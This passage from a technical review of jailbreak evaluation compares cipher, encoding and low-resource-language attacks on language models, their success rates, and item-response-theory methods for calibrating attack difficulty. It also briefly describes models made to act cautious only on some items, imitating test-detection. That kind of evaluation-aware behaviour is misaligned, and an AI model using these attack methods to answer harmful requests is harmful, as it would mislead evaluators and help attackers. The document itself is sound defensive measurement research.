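| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 0 / 16 | 90 / 88 | 0 / 46 |

All four models could read most requests in the one-layer cipher, and GPT-4o was the safest. Handa and colleagues observe that when two models decode an attack about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. Adding a second layer reversed the ranking. Success against GPT-4o nearly doubled, while success against the other three models fell, in two cases by about 40 points. The two-step model predicts this kind of reversal when an attack becomes both harder to decode and stronger.

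Across the twelve two-layer ciphers, attack success also rose with GPT-4o's ability to decode the requests, with a correlation of 0.94. GPT-4o decoded between 0% and 92% of the requests, depending on the cipher, and attack success ranged from 8% to 78%. Across the study's nine single encodings and ciphers, however, the correlation was only about 0.34, and how often GPT-4o refused requests it could decode varied greatly. It read some well-known encodings easily but rarely gave harmful answers to them, perhaps because OpenAI had included them in safety training.

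The data limit what an evaluator can conclude about the weaker models, because the Llama models often gave harmful answers even to the plain-text baseline. A high success rate under a cipher is therefore poor evidence that the cipher had any effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the well-known encoding cut success from 66% to 16%, presumably because the model could not read it.

Attack success rates also sometimes exceeded decoding rates. Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the requests in the two-layer cipher, yet the judge rated its answers to 46% of them as harmful. Dividing the success rate by the decoding rate would give an impossible compliance rate. Handa and colleagues read some replies and found that models often recovered part of a sentence and inferred the rest. A test that counts only fully decoded sentences therefore underestimates u, and mistakes by the judge may have widened the gap.

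The researchers also rewrote all 50 requests to be harmless while keeping the dangerous words, as a rough benign control. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 1.5 Flash raised false alarms on more than 16% of these under any of the five main ciphers. False alarms were most common where the models could decode the text well, so the overall rate is low partly because the models never understood some of the requests.

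### When the answer must be in cipher

An attacker can also ask for the reply in cipher, which adds a second task without changing the meaning of the request. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) compares ciphered and ordinary replies in 382 hand-labelled observations from eight models, all with requests written in a word-level cipher. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison as part of a larger study.

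| Delivery and reply format | Success, all requests | Success, understood requests | Implied comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, ordinary reply | 21.7% | 22.9% | 95% |
| One message, ciphered reply | 20.2% | 38.6% | 52% |
| Several messages, ordinary reply | 24.5% | 26.7% | 92% |
| Several messages, ciphered reply | 23.7% | 54.1% | 44% |

The last column divides overall success by success among understood requests, assuming that a model never succeeded without understanding the request. Asking for a ciphered reply nearly doubled success among understood requests but cut comprehension by about half, so overall success barely changed. Broomfield and colleagues expect success to rise as models get better at handling ciphers, and the figures show how that could happen. If comprehension returned to 95% and nothing else changed, success in one message would rise from 20.2% to about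 37%.

That forecast depends on compliance staying the same as comprehension improves, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. The labeling scheme treated every refusal as a sign of understanding, even though the model may not have been able to read the prompt. The comparison also pools eight models with very different abilities. In single messages, Claude 3 Opus understood 93.5% of requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 25.0%. Ciphered replies probably removed more of the weaker models' cases from the understood group, which would change the average even if no model became more willing to comply.

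Results for individual models suggest that robustness plays a bigger role. The larger study reports success rates for ciphered replies, counting any sign of harmful help in any of three runs as a success. In single messages, success fell from 40% for Claude 3 Haiku to 26% for Sonnet and 10% for Opus, the strongest of the three, while comprehension, as hand-labelled by Gibbs and colleagues, rose from 52.2% to 72.2% to 93.5%. When the attack was spread over several messages, success rose from 27% for Haiku to 40% for Sonnet, then fell to 21% for Opus. Three models from one company are too few to establish a peak, but this comparison is at least between models, unlike the quadratic curves of Huang and colleagues.

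### How much ability a model keeps under attack

An encoding that a model can read may still leave it too distracted to give a useful answer. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal task performance that a model loses under an attack:

tax = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack)/(accuracy without attack).

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured this for 28 attacks, 19 of which used ciphers. They applied the attacks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and tested five Claude models. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

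Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, or 20.4 percentage points of accuracy. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. The loss from attacks without ciphers fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low, while the loss from attacks with ciphers shrank more gradually as models improved.

Decoding success explains much of this trend. In transcripts from three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, decoding success and task precision had a correlation of 0.793. Haiku 4.5's performance also fell about as much on questions that needed little reasoning as on questions that needed a lot, as we would expect if it often failed to decode the question.

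The tax understates how much comprehension a weak model loses, because some guesses are correct. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions without an attack. If it understood none of the questions under the attack, it would still score about 25% by guessing, a tax of only 58%. A tax of 33% would mean it understood about 43% of the questions, assuming it answered those as accurately as usual.

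These figures measure retained ability, not willingness to comply. The questions were harmless, so a model could keep almost all of its ability under an attack and still refuse every harmful request made with the same attack. The study also covers only one company's models, and Zhu and colleagues assume that results on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful requests.

The result still matters for a joint model because, if Opus 4.6 can read nearly everything, further gains in comprehension can add little to attack success, and weak decoding no longer protects it. Whether its successors become safer or more dangerous under these attacks then depends mainly on refusal, though on difficult tasks the usefulness of their answers may still limit attacks. Averaged over the models, the tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the questions that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test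 on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average.

### Too much work or an unfamiliar format?

Researchers disagree about why models comply with encoded requests that they can read. Wei and colleagues attribute it to mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training never covered the format. Huang and colleagues instead suggest computational overload. Their attack requires a model to translate the request, write an answer, translate that answer back and judge whether any of it is harmful. If translation takes up too much of the model's limited computation, the model may do the other tasks worse, including judging harm.

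Both explanations imply that some encodings have high attack strength, but they lead to different forecasts. If overload is the cause, a stronger model should resist an old encoding better even without new safety training, because translation takes less of its capacity. If the cause is an unfamiliar format, the weakness should last until developers extend safety training to that format or the model learns to generalise better.

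The evidence for overload is mostly indirect. MMLU scores fell steadily as Huang and colleagues made encodings harder, and Zhu and colleagues found that the tax rose with the amount of text an attack added (a rank correlation of 0.69). These results show that complicated attacks interfere with ordinary tasks, but neither measurement tested whether they also make models worse at recognising harm.

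An encoding's familiarity seems to affect attack success even when the model decodes about equally accurately. In Handa and colleagues' results, GPT-4o decoded the well-known encoding 100% of the time and the one-layer cipher 98% of the time, but attacks succeeded 10% of the time with the well-known encoding and 40% with the cipher. Overload could explain this gap only if the cipher took much more effort to decode with the same accuracy.

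Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that overload isn't a complete explanation. Qwen and Tülu, like Llama, decoded the study's second encoding perfectly, slightly better than they decoded look-alike characters, but they also refused fewer harmful requests under it. Qwen refused 86% instead of 92%, and Tülu refused 44% instead of 93%. If difficulty alone reduced refusals, the models should have refused more often under the easier encoding. Attack strength therefore doesn't always rise with decoding demand, so λ is at best an average over encodings, and an evaluator should estimate d and s separately for each one.

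Both explanations could be true, for different attacks. To test for overload, an evaluator could vary how long the target model may reason before it answers and measure comprehension at each setting. If the model refused more of the requests it understood when given more time, that would favour overload, although longer reasoning might also help it apply its safety training to a new format. The evaluator could test the other explanation by adding a small amount of safety training in the new format. If this restored refusals without making decoding easier, lack of coverage was probably the main problem.

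### Evidence on current models

Encoded requests still work at least sometimes on recent frontier models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows harmful responses to ciphered requests from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. Such examples can't show whether the success rate is rising or falling as models improve.

Standard encodings may succeed much less often. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used one as a baseline against four open models, including the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, and it succeeded less than 2.5% of the time on every model. The paper did not measure whether the models understood the encoded requests, so the low rate may not reflect refusal. The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, gave harmful answers to 32.6% of the plain requests, so the encoding must have made that model less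 likely to help, which is hard to call robustness.

The September 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues measured comprehension and found that some open models still fail to refuse many harmful requests that they can read. But those models are small, and the study reports no attack success rates. To test whether newer frontier models are safer, an evaluator would need to send successive models the same encodings, graded by difficulty, and record whether each model decodes the request and whether it gives a harmful answer. Some encodings would have to be barely readable to the older models, because a set that every model reads easily would miss the range in which a stronger model may be at greater risk.

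## Estimating difficulty and robustness from the same results

Few successive models have been tested on the same items, because developers withdraw old models and newer ones face harder attacks. Item response theory can put their attack success results on one scale, but the evaluator first has to estimate how hard each item is. Psychometricians call this step calibration, and it uses the same results that are used to measure how well the models did.

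As before, an item is a request with an attack applied to it, and a safe response counts as correct. Since θ now stands for robustness alone, we write t for the single trait in the standard two-parameter model, where the log-odds of a safe response are α(t − β). The item difficulty β is still neither decoding demand alone nor attack strength alone.

### Calibration step by step

Calibration starts from a table of results, called the response matrix in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, with one row per target and one column per item. Each cell holds 1 for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one, or the share of safe responses if the evaluator repeated the test. If a target timed out, the cell should stay empty, because a missing reply contains no harmful answer and would otherwise count as safe. Items with the same result for every target have to be removed, since they don't help distinguish between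 targets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with 5,255 items and kept 5,067.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that accurate difficulty estimates need models of diverse capability. It ranks the available models, divides the ranking into roughly equal intervals and takes one model from each, plus a few from both ends. For jailbreaks, the target models should also differ widely in robustness.

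Next, the evaluator fixes the zero point and unit of the scale using either the models or the items, as Takayama and Shimizu describe. Setting the average trait of the tested models to 0 is simple, but the zero point then moves whenever the pool of models changes. Fixing the average difficulty of some reference items avoids this as long as those items stay in use.

Estimating either the traits or the item parameters requires the other, so Takayama and Shimizu alternate between them. They start from rough guesses, hold the item parameters fixed and find the traits that best explain the results. Then they hold the traits fixed, find the best item parameters, restore the zero point and unit, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. The final estimates may not be the best ones, so it is worth trying several starting points.

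In a small sample, an item can separate the tested models perfectly by chance. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimate of α grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. To check the effect, they randomly split the models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On HarmBench, those items kept 38% of their discrimination in the second half without the priors and 76% with them.

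The evaluator then checks the fit. Spagliardi and colleagues compared each item's predicted share of safe responses with the actual share and found typical errors of at most 4 percentage points. This is a weak test because, as they acknowledge, they fitted and checked the model on the same results. Each item also has its own difficulty parameter, which lets the model match that item's average. A better test is to hide some cells of the table, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones.

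Individual targets can also fit badly. A target that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of results, even if its overall score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious on only some HarmBench items, to imitate a model that changes its behaviour when it detects a test. A statistic for improbable patterns flagged at least 90% of those runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It flagged only 35% of runs when the models were cautious on every item, because uniform caution looks like a higher trait level. A jailbreak evaluator could use the same statistic to find uneven safety training, for example in a target that resists strong persuasive framings but fails on a simple encoding.

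Finally, to place a new target on the scale, the evaluator tests it on items that already have parameters, holds those parameters fixed, and estimates only t. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses this method to place models from successive half-years on a common scale. The evaluator can also add new items through targets that answer both old and new ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this kind of link suits language models particularly well because, unlike most human test-takers, they can answer every item.

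Linking may not need many items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose about ten items one at a time to suit each model, and recovered the HarmBench ranking of models outside the calibration set with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. Spagliardi and colleagues needed 17 items to reach 0.90 on HarmBench, and randomly chosen items did just as well.

### Two models that change places

Suppose model X answers 100 items from set 1 and model Y answers 100 items from set 2. X gives safe responses to 82% and Y to 50%, so X looks much safer. A third model, R, has answered both sets. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every item has a discrimination of 1, all items within a set are equally difficult, and R's trait value is zero.

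| Target | Safe on set 1 | Safe on set 2 | Estimated trait t | Predicted safe rate over both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 73% | 27% | 0.0 | 50% |
| X | 82% | not tested | 0.5 | 60% |
| Y | not tested | 50% | 1.0 | 69% |

R's results correspond to log-odds of 1 on set 1 and −1 on set 2, so the item difficulties are −1 and 1. X has log-odds of 1.5 on set 1, so its trait is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Y has log-odds of 0 on set 2, so its trait is 0 + 1 = 1. Y is the safer model once we account for difficulty.

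The reversal is less certain than the table suggests. With 100 items per set, the gap of 0.5 between X and Y has a standard error of about 0.46, and halving that error would take about 400 items per set. The result also depends entirely on R. If R's developer had trained it on attacks like those in set 1, R would make that set look too easy. If the true difference in difficulty were 1 instead of 2, X would be ahead by 0.5. An evaluator should therefore link the sets through several models from different developers.

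*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, notes that when a model skips items, its raw average silently becomes an average over a different set of items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that when results are sparse and items differ in difficulty, IRT recovers the true ranking but simple averaging does not. However, apart from its language tests, its experiments used data simulated from the two-parameter model, so they show that IRT works when its assumptions hold but don't test whether real data meet those assumptions.

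The estimated trait can also differ from the raw score when all models answer the same items. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. In the two-parameter model, passing an item with a discrimination of 2 counts twice as much as passing one with a discrimination of 1. That weighting makes sense for estimating a trait, but a harmful answer does the same damage whatever the item's discrimination, so the evaluator should also report the attack success rate.

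### What the trait measures

IRT can separate the hardness of the items from the safety of the models if four assumptions hold:

- A single trait explains how the models differ.
- Among models with the same trait, the result on one item doesn't help to predict the result on another.
- Each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every model.
- Shared items or shared models connect all parts of the table.

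The second assumption is hard to meet for jailbreaks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that it can be a problem for AI benchmarks in general, and a crossed design uses every request several times. If a developer has trained a target especially well on one topic, the target will tend to respond safely to all versions of the requests on that topic. Treating those responses as separate evidence makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

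If every target understands every item, the two-step model fits this framework. The log-odds of a safe response are then b(θ + h − s), where θ is the target's robustness, h is the request's hardness, and s is the attack's strength. So the trait t is θ, and the item difficulty β is s − h. A crossed design can separate attack strength from request hardness.

This correspondence does not hold when targets differ in comprehension or knowledge. IRT estimates whatever the items have in common, which need not be robustness. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, is a clear example because any failure to give the dangerous answer counts as safe, even if the model simply doesn't know it. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a one-trait model to 29 models' results on its biology questions, and the resulting "latent safety ability" ranked them almost exactly as the raw safety score did.

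*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, suggests that this ability mostly reflects ignorance. Ai2 fitted a statistical model with several traits to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks test safety and six test general reasoning. The method did not use these labels, but the two main dimensions it found matched the two groups. WMDP's safety score had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning and no significant correlation with the safety dimension.

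| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The last column leaves out signs because the direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary. A low BBQ score may partly mean that the model could not follow the question, which is the reverse of the problem with WMDP. BenchMIRT also separates signals within a benchmark. In WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning.

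The reasoning benchmarks made this separation possible. In the two-step model, robustness is θ = g · c + f. If g = 1, a target with c = 1 and f = 0 has the same robustness as a target with c = 0 and f = 1, and the two give identical results on every item that both understand. An evaluator cannot tell from a table of refusals alone which target's robustness comes from the family offset and which target's comes from whatever accompanies capability, but can do so with a score from outside the table, at least if it covers enough models.

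BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. But the simple average was slightly better at ranking models by their results on held-out questions. The models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. BenchMIRT also didn't measure whether each target understood a disguised request, so its reasoning dimension can't replace a decoding test.

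### One kind of safety or several

In an August 2026 study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated one trait per benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying factors that would explain the correlations between the traits. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

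They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A separate analysis of the individual items supported at least two factors, but the evidence for the third was less clear. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated, so an evaluator can infer almost nothing about how truthfully a model answers from its tendency to refuse.

The refusal factor is the most relevant to jailbreaks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test models on harmful requests, are at one end of it, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. Models that did well on either of the first two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A trait estimated from harmful requests alone is therefore partly a general tendency to refuse. If that trait were called robustness, a model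 that refuses everything would count as robust, so the benign arm is needed to identify such models.

A single benchmark may also measure several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited the HarmBench results of 81 language models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. HarmBench has direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and scored each fitted statistical model's predictions of them by log-loss, where lower is better.

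| Fitted model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One trait, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One trait, three parameters per item | 0.322 |
| Three traits, one for each kind of request | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 |

The 0.470 in the first row makes one-trait models look worse than they are, because a simpler one, with only a difficulty for each item, scored 0.330. It is fairer to compare 0.322 with 0.258. The three-trait model still scored better in all five random splits of the data.

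The copyright requests stand out most. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a text depends mainly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with recognising harm. Ai2 also found that these items were much less aligned with safety than the rest of HarmBench. In the extended two-step model, they depend heavily on w, the probability that a willing target can give a useful answer. Dropping them is sensible when estimating robustness. Without them, separating direct requests from those with context still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278.

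Spagliardi and colleagues took their HarmBench results from the same leaderboard and concluded that a one-trait model works well. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Spagliardi and colleagues mainly wanted to reproduce the ranking by overall score with fewer items. On all six of their benchmarks, the trait and the raw score had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. But one trait can summarise an overall ranking well and still fail to predict which items a model will get wrong, and a joint model of jailbreaks has to predict how a target will do against a particular attack.

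### Do models find the same items hard?

IRT assumes that an item has the same difficulty for every model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested something close to this assumption for harmful requests. They attacked several models with random variations of 159 requests and recorded how many attempts each request took to succeed. They then ranked the requests by that number for each model, with all the requests that never succeeded tied for last.

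The models largely agreed about which requests were hard. The rank correlations between them were typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The exception was a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breaking, whose correlations with the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. Hughes and colleagues suggest that circuit breaking offers a qualitatively different kind of protection.

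Some of the disagreement must be due to chance. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, the number of attempts needed has an average of 1/p and a standard deviation almost as large, so even two identical models would not produce identical rankings. The true agreement is therefore probably higher than the measured agreement. However, the correlations were lower when the researchers compared the log-transformed numbers of attempts instead of the ranks. This matters for IRT because it uses the distances between item difficulties, not just their order, to compare models that answered different items.

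These results concern how hard requests are under one kind of attack, and provide little evidence on whether attack strength is shared across models to the same degree. It may not be, since adding a second layer to the ciphers tested by Handa and colleagues made attacks more successful against GPT-4o but less successful against the other models. The circuit-breaking result also suggests a risk in linking, because item parameters estimated from conventionally trained models may misplace a new model on the scale if it has a new kind of defence.

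Evaluators can look for such problems by checking each item for differential item functioning, which means that the item is harder for one group than the group's overall trait level predicts. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar HarmBench traits. When they modeled a single trait, 13 of the 398 items behaved differently for the two developers, but only one did when they modeled a separate trait for each kind of request. Most of the apparent differences between developers may therefore have come from treating several traits as one. Stewart and colleagues do not rule out real differences, because they estimated the separate traits from the same items they were checking, which could have hidden some.

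### Objections and replies

Examination boards calibrate questions on thousands of people, but safety evaluators have only tens or hundreds of models, which can be too few for reliable estimates. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Spagliardi and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues both used variational inference, one of the methods tested, on fewer than 100 models, so their individual item parameters deserve less trust than their broad conclusions.

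Takayama and Shimizu explain that asking the same model repeatedly reduces noise in its results but does not add test-takers, and that the precision of item parameters depends mainly on the number of distinct models. A jailbreak evaluator can instead reduce the number of parameters. With 100 requests in seven versions, a standard two-parameter model has 1,400 item parameters. If item difficulty is s − h and each version has its own discrimination, the number falls to 114. The crossed design also lets the evaluator check whether some attacks work unusually well on particular requests, which would mean the simpler statistical model is wrong.

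*Related models are not independent.* Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so these 36 provide much less evidence than 36 unrelated models would. One remedy is to leave out near-duplicates. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Leaving models out worsens the shortage of models, however, and pairs just below the limit are still closely related.

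Another remedy is to score each developer's models only on items chosen using other developers' models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) divides the developers into two halves, selects items using one half's models and scores the other half's, then swaps the halves. A jailbreak evaluator could estimate item parameters in the same way, and a large difference between the two halves' difficulty estimates would show that the difficulties are not shared across developers.

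*Nearly every model passes.* An item's information about a model's trait is α² · P · (1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe response. An item that a model passes 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. Stewart and colleagues set aside three of the four HELM Safety datasets they considered because almost every model passed almost every item.

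Spagliardi and colleagues are more optimistic. On one of those datasets, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, but their traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That range contains some real information, because a score of 95.7% is clearly different from one of 99.9%. With 1,000 items, though, 99.9% means one unsafe response, so a single mistake by the judge could greatly change that model's estimated trait. Harder attacks would separate the safest models better than a more elaborate analysis of easy ones, but the easy items are still useful for linking weaker models.

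*Some items have negative discriminations*, meaning that models with a higher trait do worse on them. Forcing every discrimination to be positive, as Spagliardi and colleagues did, hides such items. The cause may be a judge that misreads good answers or, for an encoded request, it may be that models with a lower trait can't read the request. For example, if role play had dominated the test by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 would have had a higher trait than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The text encoding would then have had a negative discrimination, because GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it. The evaluator should allow negative values in a first fit, then read the replies to any item that has one and check the item's decoding score before deciding whether to discard it or move it to the two-step model.

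Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to the models used to estimate them. The parameters can also become outdated because developers train new models on published attacks. If this training makes every linking item easier by the same amount Δ, the results are the same as if the new models' general robustness had risen by Δ. Adding more of the same items can't distinguish the two. New or unpublished items can help, because a general improvement should show up on them too, while the effect of training on known attacks may not. If only some linking items have become easier, the evaluator can identify those items and drop them from the link.

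The linking models can also change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested a hosted model under the same name after two months. Its scored answers to a truthfulness benchmark differed on 33.6% of items, compared with about 2% expected from repeated runs. An evaluator who used that model to link old and new items would have treated two different sets of behaviour as one test-taker.

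## Separating language effects from weak safety training

Translating a harmful request can be an attack, but millions of people also use languages other than English for ordinary reasons. Evaluators therefore need to know why a model that refuses a request in English answers it in Swahili. The model's safety training may carry over poorly to Swahili, all models may be worse at recognising harm in that language, or the translator may have changed the request.

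Poor comprehension alone can't explain a higher rate of harmful answers in another language, because in the two-step model it only lowers that rate. It can make a language model look safer in that language than it is in English.

### The 2023 findings and what changed

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests from AdvBench into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 79% of the requests. In high-resource languages the rate stayed below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

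*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on MultiJail, a dataset of 315 harmful English requests that human translators put into nine other languages. According to a summary by Lemofouet and colleagues, harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

These figures are out of date, at least for the leading commercial models. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent AdvBench requests to GPT-4o in ten languages. The model gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the requests in every language, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The comparison with 79% is rough because each study chose its own languages and judge, but those choices are unlikely to explain most of a drop this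 large.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the translated requests, with 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. The test used only 47 requests, so the true isiZulu rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili, taken from Deng and colleagues. That figure probably comes from tests that added a jailbreak instruction to the translated request, so the contrast overstates the improvement.

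Small open models remained much more vulnerable. Atil and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6.0% of HarmBench requests in English and 54.0% in Bengali, while the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 11.5% to 44.5%. The 54.0% is a share of all the Bengali requests, so Llama's compliance rate on those it understood was at least that high.

### A separate term for each cause

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026) splits these failures into parts. Its authors, Zhang and colleagues, are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested look-alike characters. They extend the two-parameter IRT model to several languages:

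P(safe response) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The parameters are:

- θ, the model's tendency to respond safely in English
- δ, the change in that tendency when this particular model works in another language
- β, the hardness of the prompt in English
- γ, the extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts
- τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is a form of differential item functioning
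- α, the prompt's discrimination

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, which leaves the ordinary two-parameter model. A negative δ, a positive γ or a positive τ makes safe responses less likely in the other language.

Suppose that α = 2, θ = 1.5 and β = 0.5. In English, the model responds safely with probability σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)), or 88%. In Swahili, let δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5. Then θ + δ and β + γ + τ both equal 1.2, so the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. Fixing the problem specific to this prompt in Swahili (τ = 0) would raise it to 73%. Making the model's safety training as strong in Swahili as in English (δ = 0) would raise it to only 65%, but would also help with every other Swahili prompt.

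A single result can't separate these causes. With the same α, θ and β, any one of the changes below would lower the probability of a safe response from 88% to 50%. The changes differ in where else failures would appear.

| Change | Models that fail more often | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| δ = −1 | Only this model | All prompts in the language |
| γ = 1 | All models | All prompts in the language |
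| τ = 1 | All models | Only this prompt in the language |

As in any one-trait model, θ measures robustness only if the language model can read the prompts. γ measures how hard it is to respond safely to prompts in a given language, although Zhang and colleagues call it the language's processing difficulty. A language that no model could read might get a negative γ, because confused replies rarely contain anything harmful.

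### Anchor prompts and a sparsity prior

The data cannot determine γ and τ separately, because adding 0.5 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from τ for every Swahili prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. To separate the two, the evaluator needs anchors, which are prompts that are equally hard in every language once γ is accounted for.

Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts that models answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, since these provide little information. For each remaining prompt, they measured how much its fitted curve differed between English and each other language, then averaged the differences. They kept the 40 prompts with the smallest averages as anchors. A tight prior then held τ close to zero for these anchors without forcing it to be exactly zero.

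For the other prompts, they used a sparsity prior called the horseshoe, which pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few stay large where the data strongly support them. With this prior, the correlation between a language's γ and its average τ had an absolute value of 0.08, compared with 0.19 under a normal prior. Each correlation is based on only nine languages, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

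Simulations test the anchors better. The researchers simulated results in which they knew which prompts had language-specific gaps, then counted how many of those prompts their method wrongly chose as anchors. When half of all prompts had gaps, which made prompts harder as often as easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the gaps made prompts harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking at random, because the method can mistake a shift shared by half the prompts for the difficulty of the language. With a mix of gaps resembling the researchers' real estimates, 27% were wrong, but those estimates depended on the chosen anchors.

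The anchors also leave another ambiguity unresolved. Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ in a language changes no prediction, so the data determine only the difference between γ and each model's δ. The data can show that one model loses more safety in Swahili than another, but the split of their shared loss between the language itself and safety training that every developer neglected depends on the priors.

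### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues ran the full MultiJail set of 3,150 prompts on 61 model configurations from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). They collected ten replies per prompt from each configuration, about 1.9 million in total. To choose the number of repeats, they simulated models that differed in a single trait and checked how much of the variation one component could recover. It recovered 24% with one reply per prompt, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. They chose ten to limit the cost.

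GPT-5.2 labeled each reply safe or unsafe. In a sample of 300 replies, its labels matched one researcher's on 93% and another's on 97%. The researchers treated irrelevant or incoherent replies, 0.7% of the total, as missing data.

The 61 configurations come from 16 base models, each run at up to four randomness settings. Two settings of the same model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, while different models with similar rates of harmful answers differed by 0.47. The extra configurations are therefore more like repeated measurements than additional models. Translation was the only attack applied to the prompts, so the findings don't extend to encodings or persuasive framings.

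English had the highest overall rate of harmful answers, contrary to the 2023 pattern. It was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models were often worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies. When the researchers kept only one setting per base model, English was the worst language for 6 of the 16 models.

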